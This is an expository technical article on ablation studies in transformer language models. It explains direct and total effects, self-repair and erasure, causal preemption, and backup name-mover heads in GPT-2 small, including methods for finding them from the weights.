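# Self-repair and backup components as confounds for ablation evidence in language models

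## Transformers, ablation and two measures of a component's effect

Ablation means removing one part of a trained neural network and measuring how much the network's output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a behavioural deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helped produce the behaviour. Researchers use ablation heavily on language models, but when they remove one part, later parts often change in response and make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important part look dispensable. Understanding how self-repair is measured requires some background on the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and on two ways to quantify what one part contributes.

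### How a transformer adds up a prediction

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position in a text it predicts the token that comes next. Every position has its own running vector of numbers, the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that at any depth, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the stream is just the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one layer as

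$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z^l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of that layer's attention part and $m^l$ the output of its MLP part. Nothing here overwrites anything. A later layer can get rid of what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads running in parallel. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Elhage and colleagues show that each head adds its own output to the residual stream, because multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the layer's output matrix and summing the products is equivalent to the usual description, in which the results are stacked and multiplied by the whole matrix. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the word "component" for anything that adds its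 output to the residual stream, whether that is a whole attention layer, one head, an MLP layer or one neuron inside it.

A head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including that one. The dot products of the query with the keys, passed through a softmax, give weights that sum to one and determine how much the head takes from each position. The information it takes is in a third set of vectors, the values. The head averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the last position whose query matches the key at "Mary" will bring information about that name to the position where the model predicts the next word.

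A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream at that position by a matrix to get the inputs to its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each input, and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. The layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The rescaling step, normalization, divides the stream by a measure of its own size, $\sigma$. The products are the logits, one score per candidate token, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. For a fixed value of $\sigma$ all of this is linear, so the logit of any one token splits into a sum over components:

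$$\ell = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w \cdot c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last position, counting the embedding as a component. The vector $w$ is the token's unembedding vector with the learned gains of the normalization folded in. Some models add a constant.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a raw logit means little by itself. McGrath and colleagues, as well as Rushing and Nanda, therefore subtract the average logit first. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the logit difference, which in the sentence above is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Over many sentences of this type, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

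### Three ways to remove a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something, even if only a vector of zeros, and the choice of replacement matters a lot.

Zero ablation is the crudest option. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most of them made little difference to performance. But zero is not a neutral value. If a head's output stays close to some constant vector whatever the text, the later layers may have learned to depend on that constant, much as they depend on a bias term, and zero ablation removes it along with the rest of the output. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

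Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a mean and an input-dependent deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the choice of reference set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences, one name always occurs twice. Averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, because it is constant across the set, and the task requires that information.

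Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component produces on a different input. This preserves whatever the two inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend choosing the second input with this in mind. For example, running "The Colosseum is in" with outputs taken from "The Louvre is in" removes the identity of the landmark but keeps the information that the text is English and concerns a location. They also note that resampling tends to keep the model closer to its normal operating conditions than zeros or averages do. However, each replacement adds noise from the particulars of another text, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts.

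The damage measured by ablation comes partly from the missing information and partly from the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first "deletion" and the second "spoofing". To separate them, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. A constant carries no information about the input, so it deletes as much as the other methods do, and any extra damage under those methods must be spoofing. On the sentences about Mary and John, the damage from this replacement was, for the median head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small, 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. So on this task, most of the damage measured by the standard methods comes from the replacement. Researchers still have not settled on one method. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because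 the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and it treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

### Direct effect and total effect

A component can raise the logit of the correct token in two ways. It can add to that logit itself, by writing in the direction $w$, or it can supply something that later components use. The direct effect, $D$, captures only the first. Let $\ell$ be the correct token's logit in the intact model and replace the component's output $c$ with $\tilde{c}$:

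$$D = \ell - \ell(\text{component replaced, all others held at their intact outputs})$$

$$T = \ell - \ell(\text{component replaced, later components free to respond})$$

Ablation experiments normally report the total effect, $T$, so it is also called the ablation score. $T$ and $D$ are both positive when the component helps. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda subtract the intact value from the ablated one, so anyone comparing figures has to flip the signs of those two papers' ablation results. With $\sigma$ held fixed, the sum above gives $D = w \cdot (c - \tilde{c})/\sigma$. For zero ablation, this is the component's own term in the sum. For resample ablation, it is usually close to that term, because an output taken from unrelated text rarely points towards the correct token.

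Suppose the correct token has a logit of 3.0, of which head A adds 0.5, a later head B adds 0.7 and everything else adds 1.8. If we zero head A and freeze the rest, the logit falls to 2.5, so $D = 0.5$. If we instead let B respond, and B relied on A's output to identify the correct token, B's contribution might drop from 0.7 to 0.3. The logit is then 2.1, and $T = 0.9$. But B's contribution might also rise, say to 1.0, in which case the logit is 2.8 and $T$ is only 0.2.

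The gap between the two measures is the amount of self-repair:

$$R = D - T$$

In the first case $R = -0.4$ and in the second $R = 0.3$. If $\sigma$ does not change, $R is the total change in what the later components add to the logit, which here is the change in B. In a real ablation $\sigma$ usually shifts a little too, and the shift counts towards $T$. Rushing and Nanda call the first case "downstream breakage" and use "self-repair" only for the second. For a component that lowers the correct token's logit, $D$ is negative, and compensation for its loss makes $R$ negative.

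Researchers want $T$ because $D$ misses some important components. Only components at the last position add directly to the final logits, so a head that does essential work earlier in the sentence has a direct effect of zero on the prediction. Its work reaches the last position only through other heads.

Path patching gives finer control than either measure. Wang and colleagues introduced it to replace a component's output only along chosen routes, so that selected later components receive the replacement while the others still receive the original. If the only route is the one to the logits, the result is a direct effect. In their version, that route could pass through MLP layers but not through other heads, so their figures differ slightly from $D$. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes through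 a network, in effect by giving each route its own copy of the input.

### Why ablation came to count as strong evidence

An alternative to ablation is to read the model's weights directly, which works well for very small models. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, and found rules such as one that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in". Even in that model, the table for one attention head had about 2.5 billion entries. In ordinary transformers, MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters, and Elhage and colleagues said they had made little progress in understanding those layers.

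Another problem, which more work on the MLP layers would not fix, is that weights describe what one part of a model would do to another in every possible context, including many that never come up. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give an example in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer they trained. Its strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. They could delete the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output and lose only about 0.01 nats of prediction quality, but the size of a weight was a poor guide to which connections those were. Some large weights were useful, and the only way to tell which was to measure their effects on real text.

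Intervening on activations avoids this because it tests what the model uses on the input at hand. It is also unusually easy. McGrath and colleagues point out that a neural network is nearly the opposite of most systems scientists study causally, because the researcher knows the whole causal graph, can read every variable at once and can repeat an intervention as often as needed, but the variables have no obvious meaning.

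The case for ablation as a method predates most of this work on transformers. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized the field for relying too much on suggestive pictures of what single neurons respond to, and asked for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Their model example is the hypothesis that neurons selective for some feature are necessary for accuracy, which predicts that ablating them should lower accuracy. They cite a "sentiment neuron" in a text model that seemed to represent whether a review was positive, but whose removal barely affected how well the model classified sentiment. McGrath and colleagues credit this paper with proposing ablation as a gold standard for evidence. This reading is generous, because Leavitt and Morcos also warned that redundancy across neurons makes it hard to draw conclusions about a network from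 removing one neuron at a time.

More recent guidance gives ablation a specific role within a larger set of tests. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish experiments that test whether a component is necessary, by corrupting it in a normal run, from experiments that test whether it is sufficient, by restoring it in a corrupted run. They stress that neither result implies the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires both kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit, meaning a subset of components proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Restoring the components should bring the behaviour back, and ablating them should destroy it. The paper also requires the result to hold on new examples.

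The use of ablation to test whether a component is necessary rests on the expectation that $T$ is at least as large as $D$. Removing a component takes away its own contribution to the logit, $D$, and should also make every later component that depended on it work less well. $T$ should therefore be about equal to $D$ for components near the end of the model, where little comes afterwards, and much larger than $D$ for components near the start. This assumes that the later components that used the output were also helping, and that none of them does better without it. McGrath and colleagues set out the same expectation before reporting that it fails in most layers of the model they tested.

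## How compensation makes an ablation score too small

Ablating a component can have a smaller effect than the component's contribution for two reasons. Another component may start performing its function, or another component may have been cancelling part of its contribution and stop once that contribution is gone. In both cases $T$ falls below $D$, and the difference, $R$, counts as self-repair, but the model has a second way to get the answer only in the first case.

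### Two toy circuits

Suppose a component P adds 1 to the correct token's logit, so that $D = 1$ under zero ablation. The normalization factor $\sigma$ stays fixed, and the rest of the model adds the same amount in every run, so we can leave that amount out.

In the backup circuit, a later component B adds nothing to the logit while P's output is in the residual stream and adds 0.8 when that output is missing. Ablating P lowers the logit from 1 to 0.8, so $T = 0.2$ and $R = 0.8$. Ablating B alone leaves the logit at 1, and ablating both lowers it to 0.

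In the erasure circuit, a later component N subtracts 0.7 whenever P is active, so the intact logit is only 0.3. Ablating P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls to 0, which gives $T = 0.3$ and $R = 0.7$. Ablating N alone raises the logit to 1. Ablating both gives a logit of 0, a drop of 0.3 from the intact logit, which is the same as ablating P alone.

| | Backup circuit | Erasure circuit |
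|---|---|---|
| Logit, nothing ablated | 1 | 0.3 |
| Logit, P ablated | 0.8 | 0 |
| Logit, B or N ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Logit, both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| $D$ of P | 1 | 1 |
| $T$ of P | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cost of ablating both | 1 | 0.3 |

The difference between 0.2 and 0.3 comes only from the choice of numbers. If B supplied 0.7 instead of 0.8, both circuits would have $D = 1$, $T = 0.3$ and $R = 0.7$, and nobody could use those figures to tell them apart. The intact logits would still differ, but in a real model many other components add to the same logit, so its size wouldn't distinguish the circuits either. Joint ablation can distinguish them, because removing both P and B lowers the logit much more than removing P alone, while removing both P and N lowers it no further than removing P alone.

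In the backup circuit, ablating components one at a time understates what both components can do. P scores only 0.2, although it produced the whole contribution in the intact run, and B scores 0, although it can produce most of that contribution. A researcher relying on these scores would miss that the circuit has two strong components.

The erasure circuit has no spare capacity for $T$ to leave out, because nothing in it can produce the answer without P. Reading $R = 0.7$ as spare capacity would therefore be a mistake. P and N together only ever delivered 0.3, and the model loses 0.3, so $T$ is the correct net contribution and $D$ overstates it. Rushing and Nanda call the end of the cancelling anti-erasure, and they found neurons in real models that behave this way.

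### The general form

McGrath and colleagues describe both cases with one equation,

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $u$ is the input, $x$ is the component's output, which equals $u$ in the intact model, and $f$ is whatever later components add in response. They ask which functions $f$ would make the total effect of setting $x$ to zero vanish, and give two:

$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(u,u) = 0, \qquad f(x,u) = u \ \text{ for every } x \neq u \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

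Ablating the component doesn't change $y$, which stays at 0 with erasure and at $u$ with self-repair. So $T = 0$ in both cases, although $D = u$. The toy circuits above are incomplete versions of these cases with $u = 1$, where N cancels 70% of $x$ and B supplies 80% of $u$. McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" here only for the backup form, but the measured quantity $R$ includes both forms.

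The erasure function depends only on $x$, so an eraser only needs to read what P wrote. The self-repair function also depends on $u$. Once $x$ is gone, a later backup component can reproduce $u$ only if it gets the information from the input by a route that avoids the ablated component.

The self-repair function is also an on-off switch, which jumps from 0 to $u$ as soon as $x$ departs from $u$ at all. A smoother rule makes it easier to see what each experiment can measure. Let the later component add $f = bu - ex$, where $b$ is how much it can supply from the input by itself and $e$ is how strongly it opposes P. With $u = 1$, and with $J$ for the cost of ablating both components,

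$$D = 1, \qquad T = 1 - e, \qquad J = 1 + b - e$$

The erasure circuit has $b = 0$ and $e = 0.7$. Setting $b = e = 0.8$ reproduces every number in the table's backup column. Neither $D$ nor $T$ contains $b$, so measuring them more precisely won't show whether the second component can do the job. Joint ablation shows this because $J - T = b$.

A large interaction between two components shows that one compensates for the loss of the other, but not that the first could replace the second. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction as the effect of ablating both components minus the effects of ablating each alone. Under the linear rule, the separate effects are $1 - e$ and $b - e$, so the interaction is $e$, which equals $R$. It is nearly as large in the erasure circuit (0.7) as in the backup circuit (0.8).

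The linear rule also allows mixtures. A component with $b = 0.4$ and $e = 0.7$ subtracts 0.3 in the intact model and adds 0.4 when P is removed, so it is partly an eraser and partly a backup. Researchers disagree about how often real components are like this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups respond almost linearly and that many already opposed the removed part in the intact model.

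Joint ablation tests only the components researchers choose to include, and choosing them is itself a problem. Suppose the backup circuit has a third component that adds 0.8 when both P and B are missing. Ablating P and B together would then reduce the score by 0.2, the same as ablating P alone, and the result would look like erasure. A large drop from joint ablation is therefore good evidence of a backup, but a small drop is weaker evidence against one. Checking the second component's contribution in the intact run helps distinguish the two cases, because N subtracts 0.7 there and B adds nothing.

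### Firing squads and OR gates

Even if the joint ablation confirms that B is a backup for P, it is still not obvious how important P is, because B could have performed most of P's function.

Judea Pearl has an example with the same difficulty. A firing squad shoots a prisoner, and any one of the bullets would have been fatal. Each shooter can deny responsibility by saying that the prisoner would have died anyway, as artint.info's *Counterfactual Reasoning* explains. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) applies the example to ablation, with two soldiers. If only one soldier at a time is prevented from firing, the prisoner still dies, so both soldiers look innocent. To see what each is responsible for, both must be prevented from firing.

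In logical terms this is an OR gate, whose output is on if at least one input is on. Heimersheim and Nanda compare it with an AND gate, which needs both inputs, under noising (corrupting a component in a normal run) and denoising (restoring it in a corrupted run). Noising either input of an AND gate breaks the output, but denoising just one does not restore it. With an OR gate, noising one input has no effect, and denoising either one restores the output. They suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but note that real backups recover only part of the loss. If a backup replaces 70% of a component's contribution, the missing 30% is often still large enough to notice.

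The OR gate is a slightly misleading picture of the backup circuit, though. In the normal run, both of the gate's inputs are on, but B outputs zero. Copying B's normal output into a corrupted run therefore restores nothing. Denoising would find P's full value of 1 but, like noising, would miss B.

In GPT-2 small, denoising and noising can give very different results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran both on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using sentences with three unrelated names as the corrupted input. Denoising head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that help to produce the correct name, raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Noising the same head lowers it by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. This fits the backup circuit, where restoring P adds 1 and removing it subtracts 0.2. In the erasure circuit both figures would be 0.3, because N cancels the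 same share of P's output in either run. However, the gap of 2.281 combines the head's interactions with all the rest of the model, so it does not prove that a backup is responsible.

### Overdetermination and preemption

The firing squad is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes operate at once and each would have been enough. Philosophers distinguish this from preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps another from acting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees the first pull the trigger and doesn't fire. The first assassin caused the death, even though the second would otherwise have killed the dictator.

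Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, tells several such stories about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a window. If both stones hit at once, that is overdetermination. If Billy lets Suzy go first and would have thrown only if she had not, that is preemption, which has the same structure as the backup circuit. In a third story, Billy blocks Suzy's stone to protect the window. The window stays whole whether or not she throws, which matches the erasure circuit with complete cancellation.

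The total effect is a numerical version of the lawyers' but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails in cases of preemption, a problem that Hitchcock says was discovered by 1925 at the latest. A definition of causation by Pearl and Joseph Halpern handles these cases by holding other variables fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the window would not have broken without Suzy's stone, so her throw was a cause. Measuring the direct effect likewise involves holding B at its intact output of zero. B then cannot compensate for the loss of P, so P's direct effect is the full 1.

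Holding variables fixed gives a result that seems wrong when Billy blocks the stone. Hitchcock shows that if the model includes the stone's flight as a separate variable, the Halpern–Pearl definition makes Suzy's throw a cause of the window staying whole. This result comes from considering a situation in which Suzy does not throw and Billy relaxes, but her stone is in the air anyway. The direct effect has a similar problem in the erasure circuit. Getting $D = 1$ requires removing P while N keeps subtracting 0.7, so the logit drops from 0.3 to −0.7. The circuit would never do this by itself, because N subtracts only when P is active.

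Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that these are practical problems for anyone who looks for causes in a network by ablating one component at a time. He classes backup heads and the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found as preemption. In principle, a researcher can search for preempted components by ablating the ones already found and looking for others that start to matter, but overdetermination leaves no known component to start from. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts country names. If either detector is enough to push the third neuron close to its maximum, ablating only one changes very little, and a researcher may discard both. Freezing the other detector at its value from the intact run would not help, because it is already on in that run.

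Mueller argues that missing a few components to keep the search manageable could be a problem, because the omissions may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. A component with a partial substitute still shows a partial effect. Mueller accepts that this helps, but points out that researchers usually apply a threshold to decide what belongs in a circuit, which turns partial effects back into yes or no. In the backup circuit, P would pass a threshold of 0.1 but fail one of 0.3, and B would fail any threshold.

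The argument is stronger for preemption than for overdetermination. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of components pushing towards the same output usually add up, so each remains detectable. Edin and colleagues have since described something close to overdetermination inside attention heads. When two positions carry the same information and both receive a lot of attention, ablating one makes the head attend more to the other.

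Mueller suggests ablating combinations of components and also forcing a component to be active on inputs where it normally is not. The second test would detect B, because making B write its 0.8 on an input where P is inactive would raise the logit. He does not recommend giving up the counterfactual approach, because interventions on a network are easy to run and the rival theories of causation are harder to test.

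### What each measure answers

There is a good case that $T$ is correct as it stands. It measures the effect of removing a part, and removing P from the backup circuit does lower the logit by 0.2. B is as much a part of the model as P, so its response belongs in the measurement. An engineer who wants to shrink the model by deleting P needs this number, and $D$ would be badly misleading. Northcott (2021), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes further and argues that preemption does not refute the idea that causing something just means making a difference to whether it happens.

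The case against using $T$ as a general measure of importance is that it misrepresents what components do in the intact model. B added nothing in the intact run, yet P scores 0.2 with B in the model and would score 1 without it, even though P does the same thing on the same input either way. McGrath and colleagues, who found this problem while trying to automate ablation studies, object that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network computes its output. They ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that would compensate for its loss. They are also wary of relying on $D$ alone, because a layer's direct effect is hard to interpret if later layers are sure to undo part of it.

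These positions conflict only if "importance" has to be a single number. $D$ measures what P writes towards the answer in the intact run. It is the better guide to which component produced the answer in the backup circuit, but in the erasure circuit it leaves out the 0.7 that N subtracts. $T$ correctly measures the effect of removing P in both circuits. Neither measures whether the model could still produce the answer another way, which someone needs to know before concluding that an ablation has removed an ability. P's ablation score is lower in the backup circuit, which keeps 80% of its original effect on the logit after P is ablated, than in the erasure circuit, which keeps none.

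## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

The first backup heads documented in a language model are in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues were studying how the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and had found three attention heads that write the correct name. When they ablated all three to see whether they had missed any others, the model's preference for the correct name hardly changed.

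### The task and the circuit

The task is indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two people and then has one of them give or say something to the other. In the example with Mary and John at the store, John is the one giving the drink, so the next word should be the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and varied which name came first. The intact GPT-2 small does this well, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names and an average probability of 49% on the correct name, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

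A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this. They traced the circuit backwards from the logits, but it is easier to follow forwards. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads get the same information by attending to the token just after the first "John", where previous-token heads have recorded the name before it. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for "subject") then carry the information from the second "John" to the last position in the sentence. There the information enters the queries of the three name movers, 9.6,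 9.9 and 10.0, and turns their attention away from "John". The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name by adding a vector to the stream that raises its logit.

The evidence for the S-inhibition step is fairly strong. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of those four heads with outputs from altered sentences. When the replacement carried the wrong position for the first "John", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit. When it carried the right position but a random name, the difference fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore mainly pass on the position to avoid and, to a lesser extent, the name.

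The circuit also predicts that repeating the correct name as well as the wrong one can confuse the model. When Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives something away, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

Other parts of the account are less secure. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and they left the MLP layers out of the circuit. The model could still do the task after any single MLP layer except the first was ablated, but it failed when all the later ones were ablated together. This could mean that MLP layers also cover for one another, or just that a model can't do much after losing eleven MLP layers.

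### Removing the three name movers

Wang and colleagues had identified the name movers by path patching the direct route from each head to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, because these negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Every class of head in the circuit had several members, so there might have been more name movers than these three. Wang and colleagues looked for them as follows:

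1. They mean-ablated 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, averaging only over three-name sentences built on the same template, so that the grammar stayed intact.
2. They measured the logit difference again. It was only about 5% lower, a loss of roughly 0.2 from 3.56.
3. With the three heads still ablated, they repeated the path patching on the other heads to find which ones now wrote the answer.

The name movers had the largest positive direct effects of any heads, so without compensation, removing them should have hurt performance far more. The second round of path patching showed that the main contributors were now heads that had helped only slightly in the intact model. Wang and colleagues named these heads backup name movers and guessed that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had made the model robust in this way.

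Both negative heads also pushed less strongly against the correct name, and 10.7 even began to push towards it, so the backups account for only part of the recovery. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) reproduced the backup effect and compared three pairings of head groups to see which interaction helped most in predicting the results of new ablations. The interaction between the name movers and the negative heads helped most.

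Later work has replicated the basic result. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the same three heads and found that the logit difference changed by 0.28 from an intact value of 2.57, or about 11%, which is twice the original figure but still small. Ablating the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. The excess means that these heads compensate for one another, but, as with the toy circuits, it does not by itself show how much of the answer the backups can supply. *ObserverBench* (2026) also reproduced the backup behaviour by mean-ablating whole groups of heads at the last position.

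### Eight heads and a threshold

Wang and colleagues chose eight heads as backups and found that they did not all behave the same way in the intact model.

| Heads | Attend mostly to | Effect on the names |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | the correct name | copy it, like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | both names equally | copy both |
| 11.2 | the first mention of the subject | copies the subject |
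| 9.7 | the second mention of the subject | the paper describes it in two ways |

Only the first four look like spare name movers. The others show that an active head can add little to the logit difference. A head that copies both names equally raises both logits, so its contributions to the difference roughly cancel. It would only have to move some of its attention from "John" to "Mary" to increase the difference. Head 11.2 would have to change more, because it favours "John" in the intact model. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how each of these heads changes, and they described the mechanism as unclear.

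The descriptions of head 9.7 seem to conflict. The main text says that one of the eight heads seems to track the subjects of clauses and copy them, which here would be "John". The appendix says that 9.7 attends to the second "John" and "writes negatively", which would lower that name's logit. Wang and colleagues selected the head because it helps, and only the second description fits that.

The architecture also supports the appendix's description. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream as it was before that layer, so ablating 9.6 and 9.9 cannot affect 9.0 or 9.7, which is why Ahmad and colleagues left those two heads out of their own test on this circuit. Ablating 10.0 cannot affect them either, because it is in a later layer. Head 9.7 therefore writes exactly the same output after the ablation as before. If it had been copying "John" in the intact model, it would still have been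 copying "John" after the ablation, and would probably not have made the list.

Two heads that cannot respond to the ablation could still count as backups because Wang and colleagues ranked heads by the size of their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown. A head that made the same modest contribution in both runs could therefore qualify. The measured effect of such a head might also have changed a little without any change in its output, because path patching includes the route through later MLP layers, which do respond.

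The count of eight backup heads depends on how they were selected. Wang and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily" kept the heads whose effect was above 2% and that did not already belong to another group. The second condition excluded head 10.7 and some S-inhibition heads that also pushed towards the correct name after the ablation. A different threshold or order of labelling would have produced a different list. Wang and colleagues say that the exact choice makes no significant difference to how the circuit behaves, and the chosen heads are individually among the least important in it.

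An approximate list was good enough for the original purpose, but later researchers have used it as ground truth. Gong and colleagues, for example, score methods for finding backups by how well they recover these eight heads. A method could score lower for leaving out 9.0 or 9.7, even though neither head can respond to the loss of the name movers.

### A role on one task

Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on a wider range of text and found that backup name movers sometimes act as ordinary name movers, copying names even when nothing has been ablated. They report that researchers had at first thought of the two as different kinds of component, and the name "backup" does suggest a head that acts only when another fails. They don't say how often the backups copy names without ablation, so it is hard to tell whether this is the heads' main function or an occasional one.

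Rushing and Nanda also tried to make the backup heads move names on the original task without specifically ablating the name movers. They fed the backup heads, most of which are in later layers, the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to move names. So the earlier stream already contains the information these heads need, and something that happens between there and the later layers normally stops them from using it.

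Rushing and Nanda point out that feeding a later head the earlier residual stream is equivalent to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between. Because this removes everything in those layers, not only the name movers, this experiment does not prove that the name movers' own output stops the backup heads. The result still fits Rushing and Nanda's view that both groups of heads respond to the same signal, and that the name movers usually act on it first.

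A head's role can depend heavily on the task, as shown by head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, a larger model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines GPT-2 medium on indirect object identification and on a task where the model reads a list of three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. Head 19.1 was the most important head on the first task, where it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of that name. On the second task, it put most of its attention on the first token and accounted for only about 1% of the logit difference.

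Head 19.1 could still perform its function, though. When Merullo and colleagues forced it to attend to the two wrong colours, it lowered their logits, and the model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1%. The head isn't a backup, since nothing had been ablated, but it shows that a head can contribute a lot on one task and almost nothing on another, yet perform the same operation on both once it attends to the right tokens.

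### Looking for name copiers in the weights

If backups are ordinary name-copying heads that happen to contribute little on this task, researchers might be able to find them without ablating anything. A head's value and output matrices affect what it writes about a token it attends to, and these matrices are the same whether or not the head is contributing on a given sentence.

Wang and colleagues had already used this idea to check the name movers. They took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding matrix. This gives the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

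Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this kind of check into a general method, MAPS, and applied it to every head in a model. For each head they compute

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_{VO}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The entry of $M$ in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how strongly the head raises the logit of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. As in the earlier check, they usually pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying.

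If a head copies names, the largest entry in the "Mary" row of $M$ should be in the "Mary" column. Elhelo and Geva score each head by the share of names for which this is true, using 132 names for the GPT-2 models, and count the head as a name copier if the share is at least 15%. To find heads that suppress names, they repeat the test with the signs in $M$ reversed. Random matrices rarely pass this threshold. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one of the operations they tested, compared with 250 of 1,200 real heads.

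In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all three name movers and classified both negative name movers as heads that suppress names. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, including six of the eight backups. It missed one backup name mover and one head that Elhelo and Geva call a backup negative mover. The latter is presumably 9.7, the backup head that "writes negatively".

So we can find most of the backups from the weights, but only as part of a larger group. MAPS classifies 24 of the model's 144 heads as name copiers, and 15 of them are neither name movers nor backups on Wang and colleagues' list. If we assumed that every name copier other than the three name movers was a backup, we would be wrong about most of them.

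Those 15 heads do seem to copy names. Elhelo and Geva ran the model on short prompts containing a name and restricted each head's attention to that name. The heads' scores from the weights had a correlation of 0.94 with how often they promoted the name. Without that restriction, whether a head attends to the name can depend on the prompt. Head 8.11, which has a score of 0.88 from its weights, promoted the name only 23% of the time after "This is a document about" and a name, but 92% of the time in a prompt with a list of names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again.

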